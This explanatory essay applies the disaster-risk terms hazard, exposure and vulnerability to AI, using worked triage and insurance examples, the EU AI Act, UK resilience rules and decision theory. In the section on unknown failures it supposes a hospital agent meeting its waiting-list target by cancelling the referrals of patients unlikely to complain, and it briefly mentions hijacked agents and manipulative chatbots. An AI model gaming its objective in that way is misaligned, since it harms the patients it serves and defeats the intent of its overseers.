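# Reducing Exposure to AI Harms When the Hazard Cannot Be Predicted

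## What are hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and how do they apply to AI?

Disaster researchers divide risk into three components. The hazard is the source of possible harm, such as a flood or an earthquake. Exposure is the people and property within the hazard's reach. Vulnerability is how easily they come to harm once the hazard reaches them. The division is practical because a city that can't stop an earthquake can still decide where people build and how strong the buildings must be.

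Since the mid-2010s, several groups of researchers have applied the same division to artificial intelligence (AI). The hazard may be a fault in an AI system, a person who misuses one, or the sudden withdrawal of a service that others rely on. Much AI safety research addresses the hazard by looking for what a system could do wrong and trying to prevent it. This approach is limited when nobody can predict the next failure. Even then, a hospital or a bank can control its exposure by deciding how much of its business involves an AI system, and reduce its vulnerability by preparing for the system to fail.

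### Definitions

A United Nations expert working group drew up an official vocabulary for disaster risk. The group defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Because the definition includes human activity, it covers technology. The group defines exposure as the situation of people, infrastructure, housing and other tangible assets in hazard-prone areas. *Vulnerability* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people, assets or systems more susceptible to a hazard's effects.

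*AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) illustrates the components with an earthquake. The hazard is the earthquake itself, assessed by how likely it is and how strong it would be. Exposure refers to the people, buildings and infrastructure in the seismic zone. Vulnerability depends partly on whether the buildings meet seismic safety standards. No one can control the earthquake, so planners reduce exposure by limiting building in the zone, or reduce vulnerability by strengthening existing structures.

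Zanotti and colleagues also count response plans and temporary shelters under vulnerability. The UN group calls these coping capacity, the ability of people, organizations and systems to manage adverse conditions with the skills and resources they have. The distinction is worth keeping because whether a house falls depends on the strength of its walls, while what happens to its occupants afterwards depends on rescue crews and shelters, and a town can have one without the other. PreventionWeb, the UN office's information site, cautions against treating capacity as simply the opposite of vulnerability, since poor and vulnerable people have capacities too. Below, coping capacity means the ability to respond and recover after harm has begun.

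### The risk equation

Researchers often write the relation between the components as a product:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

For natural disasters, modelers can take this formula almost literally. As PreventionWeb's *Disaster Risk* explains, they estimate the probability of a shock of a given intensity at a given place, inventory the property there, and use vulnerability functions to estimate the resulting loss. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applies the same formula to AI less literally, calling it "notional" and saying that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Hazard here means how severe and how prevalent a danger is. An analyst brings in probabilities afterwards, when adding up the risks from several hazards, by weighting each by its chance of occurring. The UN group is more cautious still. It defines disaster risk as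 a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, but does not specify the function.

The multiplication sign does mean that the risk disappears if any factor is zero. Two typhoons crossed the north-west Pacific within weeks of each other in 2013. Lekima, with winds of around 240 kilometres per hour, had no impact on people or assets. Haiyan affected 11 million people and caused more than 6,000 casualties. PreventionWeb's *Exposure* attributes the difference to what lay in each storm's path. Haiyan was also stronger, with winds of 315 kilometres per hour, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exposure, but Lekima could have been just as strong and still harmed nobody over empty sea.

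Hazard, exposure and vulnerability can be multiplied to represent risk, but they need not have natural units, and changing one can change another. The lecture *AI-Related Risk* (Schiaffonati, Chiffi and Zanotti, 2026) describes an insulin pump that uses an AI model of one patient's glucose levels. Suppose the patient develops a new illness that alters those levels. The model is now wrong, and the pump may deliver the wrong dose. If the patient has also come to rely on the pump and checks it less, they are more vulnerable to the error than they would have been on the first day of use. Halving one factor therefore may not halve the risk, because the change may increase another factor.

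Hendrycks and Mazeika give a second version, which takes recovery into account:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

Dividing by the ability to cope gets the direction right, since a society that recovers well suffers less from the same event. But it also makes the risk grow without limit as that ability approaches zero. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept this result for the case where people lose control of a powerful AI system, in which lower exposure may or may not help.

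### A worked example

Consider a health service with an AI triage tool, which asks patients about their symptoms and advises them to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. The figures that follow are invented. Each year there is a 2% chance that the tool gives bad advice for one day, perhaps after a faulty update. On that day 10,000 patients use it, and 5% of them come to harm because they act on the advice. The expected number of people harmed per year is:

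0.02 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 10

The three factors can literally be multiplied here because they are a probability, a count and a share. The service could act on any of them.

| Factor | Measure | Calculation | People harmed per year, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | The tool runs as it is | 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.05 | 10 |
| Hazard | Staff test each update on old cases before release, which halves the chance of a bad day | 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.05 | 5 |
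| Exposure | The service sends only 2,000 patients a day to the tool and the rest to nurses | 0.02 × 2,000 × 0.05 | 2 |
| Vulnerability | A nurse reviews the advice before the patient acts on it, so that only 1% come to harm | 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 | 2 |

Coping capacity would reduce the harm after it occurred. If staff could call back every patient the next morning and undo half of the harm, the original figure of 10 would fall to 5.

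The measures would work less neatly than the table suggests. The calculation leaves out drawbacks of the cap on users, because nurses also make mistakes and the 8,000 patients diverted from the tool might wait longer. The nurse's review works only if the nurse is willing to disagree with the tool. Schiaffonati and colleagues note that a doctor who relies too heavily on an AI system for diagnosis is more likely to repeat its error.

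No single year would match the expected value of 10 people harmed. On average, the tool harms nobody in 49 years out of 50, and in the other it harms 500 people in a day. An emergency department that could treat ten extra patients over a year might not be able to treat 500 at once. With the cap, a bad day harms 100 people, so lower exposure also leaves the department better able to cope.

Of the three numbers, the health service is least likely to know the 2%. If the true chance were 10%, the expected harm would be 50 without the cap and 10 with it. The cap removes four-fifths of the expected harm whether the chance is 2% or 10%, but whether that reduction justifies the extra nurses still depends on the unknown chance. Under severe uncertainty, where nobody can list the failures or give them meaningful probabilities, the service would have to decide some other way.

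### How the split reached AI

The idea came into the study of extreme technological risk partly through law. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first published in 2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas argue that researchers of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse) had concentrated on hazards. They write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". They sort both vulnerability and exposure into four types, according to how people became vulnerable or exposed.

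| Type | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Comes with being human, such as the need for food, water and air | Comes with living on Earth, such as exposure to supervolcanoes |
| Passive, or indirect | Results from omission, such as the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes | Follows indirectly from arrangements with another purpose, such as AI, nuclear power or synthetic biology |
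| Active, or direct | Results from negligence, such as security flaws in computer chips that the whole world uses | Follows directly from arrangements with another purpose, such as deforestation |
| Intentional | Someone maintains it on purpose, such as back doors that intelligence services leave in critical software | Someone imposes it on purpose, such as the nuclear weapons that states keep for deterrence |

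The types classify weaknesses by origin, which helps show who could remove them. Law cannot change the human need for air, but Liu and colleagues expect regulation to be more effective against vulnerabilities toward the bottom of the list. In the triage case, a hospital would have a passive vulnerability if it never wrote a procedure for working without the tool, and an active one if it dismissed its triage nurses once the tool arrived. Liu and colleagues concede that passive and active vulnerabilities are hard to separate in institutions.

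More importantly, they argue that an ordinary hazard in the equation can produce just as grave a result as a spectacular one if vulnerability or exposure is extreme. On that reasoning, a routine outage of an AI model that hospitals, banks and power companies all use could do more damage than a much stranger failure in a model with few users. They exempt a small class of hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. Their argument is conceptual, with examples from the history of fallen civilizations, and they don't measure how often small shocks have such effects.

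Machine learning researchers Hendrycks and Mazeika used the equation to sort safety research. Alignment research reduces the hazard by trying to rid AI systems of dangerous tendencies such as dishonesty or the pursuit of power. Robustness research reduces vulnerability by making systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research reduces exposure by trying to detect misuse and hidden or unexpected behavior. Systemic safety, their name for work on the wider setting in which people build and use AI, can reduce all three.

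Monitoring can reduce exposure, but only if someone acts on what it detects. In the triage example, if a monitor catches the bad advice at noon and staff switch the tool off, only the morning's patients have used it, perhaps 5,000 of the 10,000. The scheme includes little on the most direct way to limit exposure, which is to decide how widely to deploy a system. Companies, public services and regulators mainly make that choice, so a list of research areas was unlikely to cover it in much detail.

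Zanotti and colleagues applied the components to AI products already in use and asked which one makes a given system risky. For software that manages road traffic or the supply of water and electricity, they point to the hazard, because a malfunction can directly endanger lives. For the recommender systems that choose what users see on large online platforms, they point to exposure, because a single bad recommendation usually does little damage but the systems reach enormous numbers of people. For robots in elderly care or AI in schools, the concern is the vulnerability of the users. Zanotti and Chiffi (2025), in *Artificial Afterlife*, raise the same concern about griefbots, chatbots that imitate a dead person, because their users may be in mourning.

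If risk is hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability, a severe hazard poses no risk when nobody is exposed to it. For example, a traffic system that fails on a closed test track endangers nobody. Zanotti and colleagues, however, suggest that a severe hazard is enough to make a system high-risk, whatever the exposure and vulnerability. Their high-risk label makes more sense as a presumption, because traffic and power systems almost always operate where they could harm people.

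### Which sense of exposure

These works define exposure differently. Zanotti and colleagues, like the UN group, use it to mean the people and assets that a hazard could harm. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and describe exposure as an inventory of the elements within a hazard's range, including intangible things such as privacy and the right to asylum. Hendrycks and Mazeika mean the extent to which people, property and systems are subject to a hazard. Liu and colleagues mean the interface, or "reaction surface", where a hazard meets a weakness. This lets them classify the internet itself as an exposure, because it opens new points of contact between the two.

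A recent survey departs further by treating exposure as one part of vulnerability. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025 and judged, among other things, how vulnerable different sectors are. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the survey's organizers, defines exposure as the extent to which an organization's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. It uses "sensitivity" for what disaster researchers would call vulnerability. A sector that ranks as highly vulnerable in the survey may therefore simply use a great deal of AI. Such mismatches are common in the field. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and found the same word used for different problems.

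In the triage case, what counts as exposure depends on the definition. Under the UN definition, it is the 10,000 patients. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, it is the contact between faulty advice and patients inclined to follow it, and under the survey's, it is the health service's dependence on the tool. From here on, exposure means the people, services and assets that a hazard could reach. This keeps exposure separate from vulnerability, and an operator can count what is exposed without first knowing how frail each patient is.

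An AI system's exposure depends on the hazard, so a single number can't describe it. If a tool that advises patients gives bad advice for a day, the advice reaches the patients who use it that day, while a leak of its records could affect everyone who has ever used it.

### Probability and severity in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk more simply, as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). This definition is consistent with the three-part equation. In the triage example, the probability is 2% and the severity is 500 people harmed, so the product is again 10.

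A combined figure of 500 people harmed doesn't show whether the number reflects wide exposure or high vulnerability. One system might reach 500 frail patients and harm all of them, while another might reach a million people and harm one in 2,000. Probability and severity can be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. The frail patients need protection or a different service, while the operator of the large system could do most by limiting its reach. A regulator who sees only the combined figure has no reason to prefer one remedy to the other.

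Novelli and colleagues objected that the draft law tied risk categories to broad areas of application and neglected how hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact in a particular setting. They proposed assessing concrete scenarios, so that the same system could fall into different categories in different circumstances. That would be more accurate, but a company would find it harder to know in advance which rules apply to it.

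The adopted law takes account of exposure and vulnerability in one place, Article 7, which lets the European Commission add new uses to the list of high-risk systems. In doing so, the Commission must consider how widely people use a system or are likely to use it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*) and whether those it could harm are in a vulnerable position (SpringLex, *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*). But the Commission can add a use only within areas that the list already covers. *Risk levels*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives personalized product suggestions as an example of AI without particular risks. If such a system serves none of the listed areas, the Commission cannot use Article 7 to reclassify it, however many people it reaches.

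## Can exposure be assessed when nobody knows what will fail?

In the triage example, the health service knew what a bad day would look like but not how likely one was. Operators of AI systems often know neither. What they can still learn about their exposure depends on exactly what they don't know.

### What may be unknown

Sometimes people can describe a failure but cannot put a probability on it. Zanotti and colleagues give the example of a general-purpose model, one that people can adapt to many tasks, that is able to write code. Anyone can foresee that somebody will get around its safeguards and have it write malware, but nobody can say how likely this is before the system is in wide use. Similarly, *Dark Speculation* (2025) lists classes of catastrophe, such as disrupted transport, power grid failures, new pathogens and unauthorized control of weapons, and notes that the distribution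 of losses is unknown for each.

Timing can be unknown even when the event is close to certain. A bank that rents a model from an outside company can expect the company to replace it one day, but Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that the version may change without notice. Knowing the probability wouldn't reveal the date either. If the triage tool had a 2% chance of a bad day each year, the average wait would be 50 years, but the bad day could still come tomorrow.

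Exposure is hardest to assess when nobody has thought of the kind of failure that will occur. Any example must be invented or taken from a failure that has already happened. Suppose a hospital gives an agent, an AI system that takes actions, the job of shortening its waiting list, and the agent cancels the referrals of patients who are unlikely to complain. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that AI systems may satisfy their objectives in ways their designers did not anticipate, and advise assessors to add an ample margin to their risk estimates for such "unknown unknowns".

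### The objection

Who is exposed depends on the hazard. Planners can map a seismic zone because they know how earthquakes behave, but nobody can draw an equivalent map for a failure of unknown form. Bad advice from a triage tool and a leak of its records would affect different groups of patients, and an unlisted hazard might affect another group entirely.

Zanotti and colleagues argue that hazard, exposure and vulnerability, the three components of risk, are all hard to estimate for general-purpose AI. Hazard is hard to estimate because people use these models for tasks the developers never planned, and because most of the software is proprietary. Exposure is hard to estimate because anyone can use many of the models for free, and the number of users and uses keeps growing. Judging vulnerability requires knowing both the harmful uses and the people they affect. Zanotti and colleagues accept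 that estimating risk might be manageable for simpler systems, such as those that follow explicit symbolic rules in a controlled environment.

A hospital manager needs to know which of the hospital's own services use a general-purpose model, and can find out without knowing who else uses it or what will go wrong. Nobody can compile a full list of the people and things the model could harm, but that is a problem for those who have to consider all its users, such as developers and regulators.

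### Starting from the function

The manager picks a function that must not stop and asks how people would cope if it did, whatever the cause. A triage tool can fail in many ways, but the result for patients is often the same lack of usable advice.

All-hazards planning applies this idea to towns and counties. *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes a base plan, which covers what applies to every emergency, and a set of annexes. Each functional annex covers one function, such as sheltering people who have lost their homes. FEMA asks planners to define the responsibilities and tasks for that function before, during and after an emergency. A flood and a chemical spill can both drive people from their homes, so one sheltering annex serves for both. FEMA's checklist for schools, the *CPG 101 Hazard-Specific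 Annex Content Guide Checklist*, puts needs that only one hazard creates in a separate annex.

Planning therefore still includes identifying hazards. Under the six steps in FEMA's *Comprehensive Planning Guide 101 (CPG 101)*, planners form a team, then identify hazards and assess risks before setting priorities and goals. They then develop the plan, have it reviewed and approved, and maintain it. FEMA also advises them to work through the consequences of emergencies other than the most threatening ones.

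British financial regulation focuses even less on the cause. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience*, which sets out what the regulator expects of banks and insurers, assumes that disruptions will happen from time to time. The rules took effect in March 2022, and firms had until March 2025 to meet them in full.

A firm begins by listing its important business services. A service is important if it has identifiable outside users and its disruption could endanger the firm, the UK's financial stability or, for insurers, the protection of policyholders. The list should be fairly short. It leaves out internal services such as payroll, but the analysis includes any internal task that a listed service can't run without. For example, if traders need clearance from the risk department before executing a trade, that clearance counts as part of trade execution.

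For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the maximum tolerable disruption and must include a length of time. The regulator tells firms to set it without considering the disruption's cause or probability. Managers can imagine a one-day outage, ask whether it would put anything vital at risk, and lengthen the outage until it would. If five days without the service would threaten financial stability, the tolerance must be shorter than five days. It must also apply at the busiest times.

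The firm then maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs, including anything from outside suppliers. The maps show where the firm is exposed. If four services need the same AI model, all four are exposed to whatever may happen to it.

Finally, the firm tests whether it could stay within its tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The regulator suggests drawing scenarios from past incidents and near misses, but these are little help against a new kind of failure. Testers can also make a scenario harsher, without specifying a cause, by removing more resources or removing them for longer. For example, a bank can rehearse three days without its language model and leave open whether hackers or its provider's bankruptcy caused the outage. If the test shows that the bank would exceed its tolerance, the bank has to fix the weakness or its board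 has to justify accepting it.

The word "plausible" means that assessing exposure still involves some judgment about hazards. The Prudential Regulation Authority doesn't ask firms to withstand circumstances that are "beyond severe or implausible". It accepts that some firms could not keep a service within tolerance if power or telecommunications failed. Each board therefore still makes a rough judgment of probability when it decides which losses are too far-fetched to prepare for.

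The triage service could set a tolerance with simple arithmetic. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 patients a day contact the service at an even rate, and that the nurses on duty can advise 2,000 of them. If the tool goes down, 8,000 patients a day, or about 333 an hour, get no advice. If managers judge that no more than 4,000 people can safely wait at once, they have 12 hours before the queue reaches that limit. On a busy morning, when patients arrive at twice the usual rate, the queue grows by 750 an hour and they have a little over five hours. These time limits are the same whether a faulty update or a cyberattack disabled the tool. Managers can use them to decide how quickly extra nurses must arrive, but how much to pay to keep those nurses available still depends partly on how often the tool fails.

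In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) apply similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. They sort catastrophes by the critical system that breaks, how the damage spreads around the world, and the failures of prevention or response that allow it. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could each block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, and other ways of producing food would help after any of them.

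Avin and colleagues illustrated the scheme with eight known scenarios, including weaponized AI. They concede that even exploring every combination in the scheme would not guarantee against "black swans", events nobody foresaw. A new hazard might also break something missing from their list of critical systems. But what people need to survive changes much more slowly than what AI systems can do, so that list should stay useful longer than a list of AI failures.

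*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that some complex systems carry systemic risks that no amount of controlled testing can reveal. It therefore focuses on whether harm would stay local or could spread globally. Before anyone has identified a specific way an AI model could fail, an assessor can begin to answer that question by looking at how widely people use the model and what it connects to.

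### Harms that interrupt nothing

Planning around functions works well for some AI misuse. A hospital that can treat patients without its computers is prepared for an attack with AI-written malware, even if it uses no AI. But planners using this method look for services that stop, so they can miss AI failures that leave every service running.

Shelby describes a credit-scoring model at a firm that gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model still scores each application on time, and every measure of availability stays normal, but its decisions get steadily worse. This decline would never breach a tolerance stated only in hours of outage. The British rules partly allow for this. The Prudential Regulation Authority treats a service that continues without sufficient integrity as outside its tolerance, and notes that continuing a service on unreliable data may do more damage than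 suspending it. A bank can therefore define the function as making sound credit decisions, but then it also needs a tolerance for wrong output.

Slow loss of judgment is harder to assess. Suppose doctors rely on a diagnostic model for years and lose the ability to spot its mistakes. Patients still receive diagnoses, perhaps faster than before, and service is interrupted only when the model is unavailable and the doctors can't work without it. A hospital could discover the problem earlier by rehearsing an outage, but a whole population can't rehearse one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes among its risks that people will delegate key decisions to AI and become "cognitively enfeebled". No organization is responsible for a society's capacity to think for itself, so none can set a tolerance for losing it.

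Manipulation depends on a working service, because a chatbot would need to be available, quick and popular to steer millions of users toward a false belief. An election authority could name informed voting as the function to protect, but it would struggle to measure a disruption to it, let alone decide how much disruption to tolerate.

Small harms can also add up. An impact tolerance limits the damage from a single disruption, and the regulator tells firms to disregard how often disruptions are likely to occur. Fifty 11-hour outages would each fall within the triage service's ordinary 12-hour limit. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how many disturbances could spread through connected systems and compound until they cross a critical threshold and cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines how a local failure could become global through infrastructure,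 but adds that humanity could lose power gradually and permanently without any such incident.

The objection largely holds for harms like these, because an assessor has to name at least the kind of harm before counting who is exposed to it.

### Criticism of generic plans

Even when a function does stop, a plan written for any cause may suit the actual one badly. In *The COVID-19 pandemic challenge to the All-Hazards Approach for disaster planning*, Peleg, Bodas and colleagues (2021) note that the all-hazards approach assumes hazards have enough in common to share some of the preparation. They cite a growing literature that finds many flaws in the approach, and see the pandemic as a further challenge to it. They discuss an alternative, the "top-hazards approach", which gives priority to particular hazards.

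A generic plan that works for a flood could fail in a pandemic. After a flood, officials can gather people in shelters and call in help from neighboring regions, but in a pandemic the shelters would spread the disease and the neighbors would have no help to spare. Avin and colleagues raise a related concern that conventional disaster response, which relies on recovery and compensation, is inadequate where there is little time to react and no second chance.

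AI failures could expose the same weakness. Suppose a hospital plans to borrow nurses from the next hospital when its triage tool fails. The plan works for a local fault but fails if both hospitals use the same model and it goes down everywhere. The hospital can notice this without predicting the cause, as long as it asks how far a failure could extend and how long it could last. FEMA's hazard-specific annexes can cover such differences, at least for hazards that planners have thought of.

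### How far can hazards be forecast?

Other researchers would put more effort into forecasting the hazard. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation to formal risk modeling. An analyst builds scenarios that trace the steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimates how likely and how severe each one is. They insist on both parts because estimates leave gaps unless they are based on scenarios, and decisions about costs require estimates. They criticize existing AI work for measuring mainly model capabilities, which are an input to a risk estimate but by themselves a poor guide to harm in the world.

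Engineers at nuclear plants use an established technique called probabilistic risk assessment to trace the sequences of events that could damage the core and calculate their probabilities. For a power grid, analysts can diagram the generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that the technique can't be applied directly to AI because a modern AI model doesn't divide neatly into parts with their own failure rates, and fine-tuning or a new release can change how it behaves.

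In this adaptation, assessors start with the system's capabilities, knowledge and available actions, and trace how these could lead to harm in society. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their assumptions.

A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose assessors can say only that the triage tool's yearly chance of a bad day is between 1% and 10%. A bad day harms 500 people without the cap on users and 100 with it, so the cap spares an expected 4 to 40 people a year. A health service that would hire the extra nurses to spare three people a year can decide to hire them, but one that would hire them only to spare 20 can't decide from this range alone.

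Assessors can estimate a band only for a failure that someone has described. A systematic search can identify failures nobody had described, leaving only their probability uncertain, but it won't find them all. Touzet and colleagues call AI risk modeling "still in its infancy" and expect large gaps in knowledge to persist as long as developers build AI as they do now. A firm could reasonably use forecasts to choose which losses to rehearse first, and still rehearse the loss of a vital service for which it has no forecast.

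### Do experts agree more about vulnerability than about probability?

If vulnerability were easier to judge than the hazard, experts should agree about it more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* offers some evidence from a Delphi survey of 272 experts. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

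The experts scored the vulnerability of 14 sectors on a scale from 1 to 5. The survey defined vulnerability broadly, to include exposure. For most risks, the most vulnerable sectors were information (which includes broadcasting and telecommunications), national security and finance. Health care had a median score of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Sectors that use less AI, such as agriculture and manufacturing or hotels and food services, generally scored 2 or 3.

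The experts rated vulnerability to named risks, so the objection that exposure is relative to a hazard still applies to their scores. But the same three sectors were rated among the most vulnerable to very different risks. This may be because part of a sector's exposure comes from how heavily it relies on AI for critical work, whatever goes wrong. One participant gave much the same explanation.

To estimate probability, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody adds safeguards specific to AI.

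The study can't show whether the experts agreed more about vulnerability than about these probabilities, because the organizers did not test the probabilities for consensus. For vulnerability, consensus meant that at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and that most experts chose the median itself. When the experts rated groups such as AI users, developers and the wider public, 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings met this standard, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The standard itself explains some of that gap, because "extremely vulnerable" is 5, the top of the scale, and a median of 5 means that at least half the experts chose it.

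The published intervals around the probabilities show how precisely the survey estimated each average, and they don't measure agreement among the experts either. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average chance of catastrophe was 21.5%, with an interval from 16.9% to 26.4%, but individual experts could be much further apart. The organizers report that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe.

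More evidence might narrow one of the two disagreements more than the other. The organizers regard who is exposed to which risk as largely a factual question that better data could in principle resolve. They note that there is no historical record for checking the probability of dangerous capabilities, or of AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones.

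## Which safeguards pay off whichever failure arrives?

Once an operator knows which of its services depend on an AI system, it has to decide how to protect them. It could limit how many people use the system, buy software that catches bad output, or keep enough staff to do the work by hand. Nobody can say how likely each failure is, but the operator can compare some safeguards without that information.

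### When the probability cancels out

Suppose an operator halves exposure and nothing else in the risk equation changes:

Hazard × (Exposure ÷ 2) × Vulnerability = Risk ÷ 2

Halving exposure halves the risk whether the hazard occurs once a decade or once in a thousand years. Two safeguards against the same hazard can therefore be compared without knowing how often it occurs. If a cap on users halves exposure and staff training cuts vulnerability by a quarter, the cap leaves 50% of the original risk and the training leaves 75%. If the two cost the same, the cap is the better choice.

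An operator that faces several hazards adds up the expected harm from each. A measure that halves exposure to all of them halves the total, whatever their probabilities. Most measures reduce some risks more than others. The cap on the triage tool removes 80% of the expected harm from bad advice, but it might remove only 10% of the expected harm from a leak of patient records. The total would then fall by between 10% and 80%, depending on the relative size of the two risks. A health service that knows neither probability could still count on a reduction of at least 10%, but it would have no such guarantee if the cap did nothing about leaks.

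All this assumes that the hazard doesn't depend on exposure. An earthquake is as likely under an empty field as under a city, but a hacker may prefer to attack the AI model with the most users, so halving exposure may change the hazard too.

### Why cost brings the probability back

The cancelling argument can rank safeguards of equal cost, but it can't show that any of them is worth buying. Halving exposure saves, on average, half of the risk each year. If the measure costs C a year, it pays for itself only when

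Hazard > 2C ÷ (Exposure × Vulnerability)

Suppose a failure would cost a company £10 million and halving its exposure costs £1 million a year. The measure pays for itself on average only if the yearly chance of failure is above 20%.

Safeguards also differ in which failures they help with. For example, an insurer that uses an AI agent to settle claims could face three failures. The agent's provider could have an outage, which would stop all claims from being settled. The agent could make silent errors, paying the wrong amounts while appearing to work normally. An attacker could hijack the agent and misuse its access to the insurer's accounts. The insurer can buy a filter that checks each payment for errors, or pay for a tested fallback, a trained team that takes over the claims when the agent is switched off. The table gives invented losses in millions of pounds, including the cost of the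 safeguard, for a year in which one of the failures happens.

| Measure | Provider outage | Silent errors | Hijacked agent | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Filter against silent errors (cost 1) | 11 | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| Tested fallback (cost 2) | 4 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The filter works very well against the failure it was built for, but the £1 million spent on it is wasted if either of the other two happens instead. The fallback helps most in an outage, when everyone can see that the agent has stopped. It helps less with silent errors, because the team takes over only after somebody notices them, and by then the insurer has already paid many wrong claims.

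A cautious manager might choose the measure whose worst loss is smallest, which is the fallback, at 8. Another rule uses regret, which is an operator's loss minus the smallest loss it could have had if it had known which failure was coming. In an outage the smallest possible loss is 4, so an insurer that bought the filter and lost 11 has a regret of 7.

| Measure | Provider outage | Silent errors | Hijacked agent | Worst regret |
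|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 6 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Filter against silent errors | 7 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Tested fallback | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people who can't assign probabilities should choose the option with the smallest worst regret. Here that option is again the fallback, with a worst regret of 6.

Neither rule uses probabilities, so following either one would still mean choosing the fallback if 99% of failures were silent errors, which would be foolish. If the other two failures are equally likely, the filter has a lower average loss than the fallback only when silent errors make up more than about 48% of failures. People can use this threshold without agreeing on the exact share. For example, a manager who thinks that 10% of failures are silent errors and one who thinks that 40% are should both prefer the fallback to the filter.

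The table also leaves out the years in which nothing fails, when the fallback costs £2 million and achieves nothing. If the three failures are equally likely, the fallback costs less on average than doing nothing only when the yearly chance of a failure is above about 35%. Between roughly 33% and 37.5%, the filter is the cheapest option because it costs less than the fallback in years without a failure. At a 5% chance, doing nothing costs £0.5 million a year on average and the fallback about £2.2 million. The insurer might still buy the fallback if a £10 million loss would bankrupt it, but it could not expect to save money.

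Another oddity of the regret rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change its recommendation. Suppose a vendor offers a second filter that cuts the total loss from silent errors to 0.5 but raises the loss from an outage to 20. The lowest possible loss from silent errors is now 0.5, so the fallback's worst regret rises to 7.5, while the original filter's stays at 7. The rule now recommends the original filter, although neither that filter nor the fallback has changed.

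The insurer could also buy both measures for £3 million. If the fallback adds nothing to the filter's protection against silent errors, the losses become 5, 4 and 8. The worst loss is no better than with the fallback alone, but the worst regret falls from 6 to 2. Buying both is the cheapest choice on average only if the yearly chance of a failure is above 60%.

### Anticipation or resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and recover from them. He objected to anticipation largely because a society that tries to prevent every danger it can imagine spends most of its effort on dangers that never arrive, and has less left for the one that does. Money, knowledge and spare capacity, by contrast, can be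 used against almost any problem. Wildavsky still favored anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

The filter is a form of anticipation, and the fallback is mostly a form of resilience. But Wildavsky's argument depends on being able to recover from mistakes and learn from them. It is persuasive when an insurer overpays some claims, but much less so when a failure destroys the insurer.

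Anticipation can also leave a system more fragile. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle showed how in a 1999 paper on what they called highly optimized tolerance. In one of their models, a forester plants trees on a grid where sparks fall more often in some places than in others. Firebreaks take up space that could hold trees, so to get the most timber, the forester puts many where sparks are common and few where they are rare. The forest yields well and most fires stay small. But if the pattern of sparks changes, or a single firebreak has a gap, a fire can burn down one of the large unbroken stands.

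The fragility in the model comes from optimizing a limited resource against a known pattern of threats, so the model doesn't prove that every specialized safeguard is dangerous. An insurer would repeat the forester's mistake if it bought the filter, saw errors fall, and dismissed the staff who used to check claims by hand. Its losses in an outage could then be well above the 11 in the table.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes at the research organization RAND, set out a way to choose a plan without settling the probabilities first. The approach is now called robust decision making. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan against a very large number of possible futures. They look for common features among the futures in which it does badly, change the plan to deal with those cases, and test it again. Finally, they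 show decision-makers which weaknesses remain and what it would cost to remove them.

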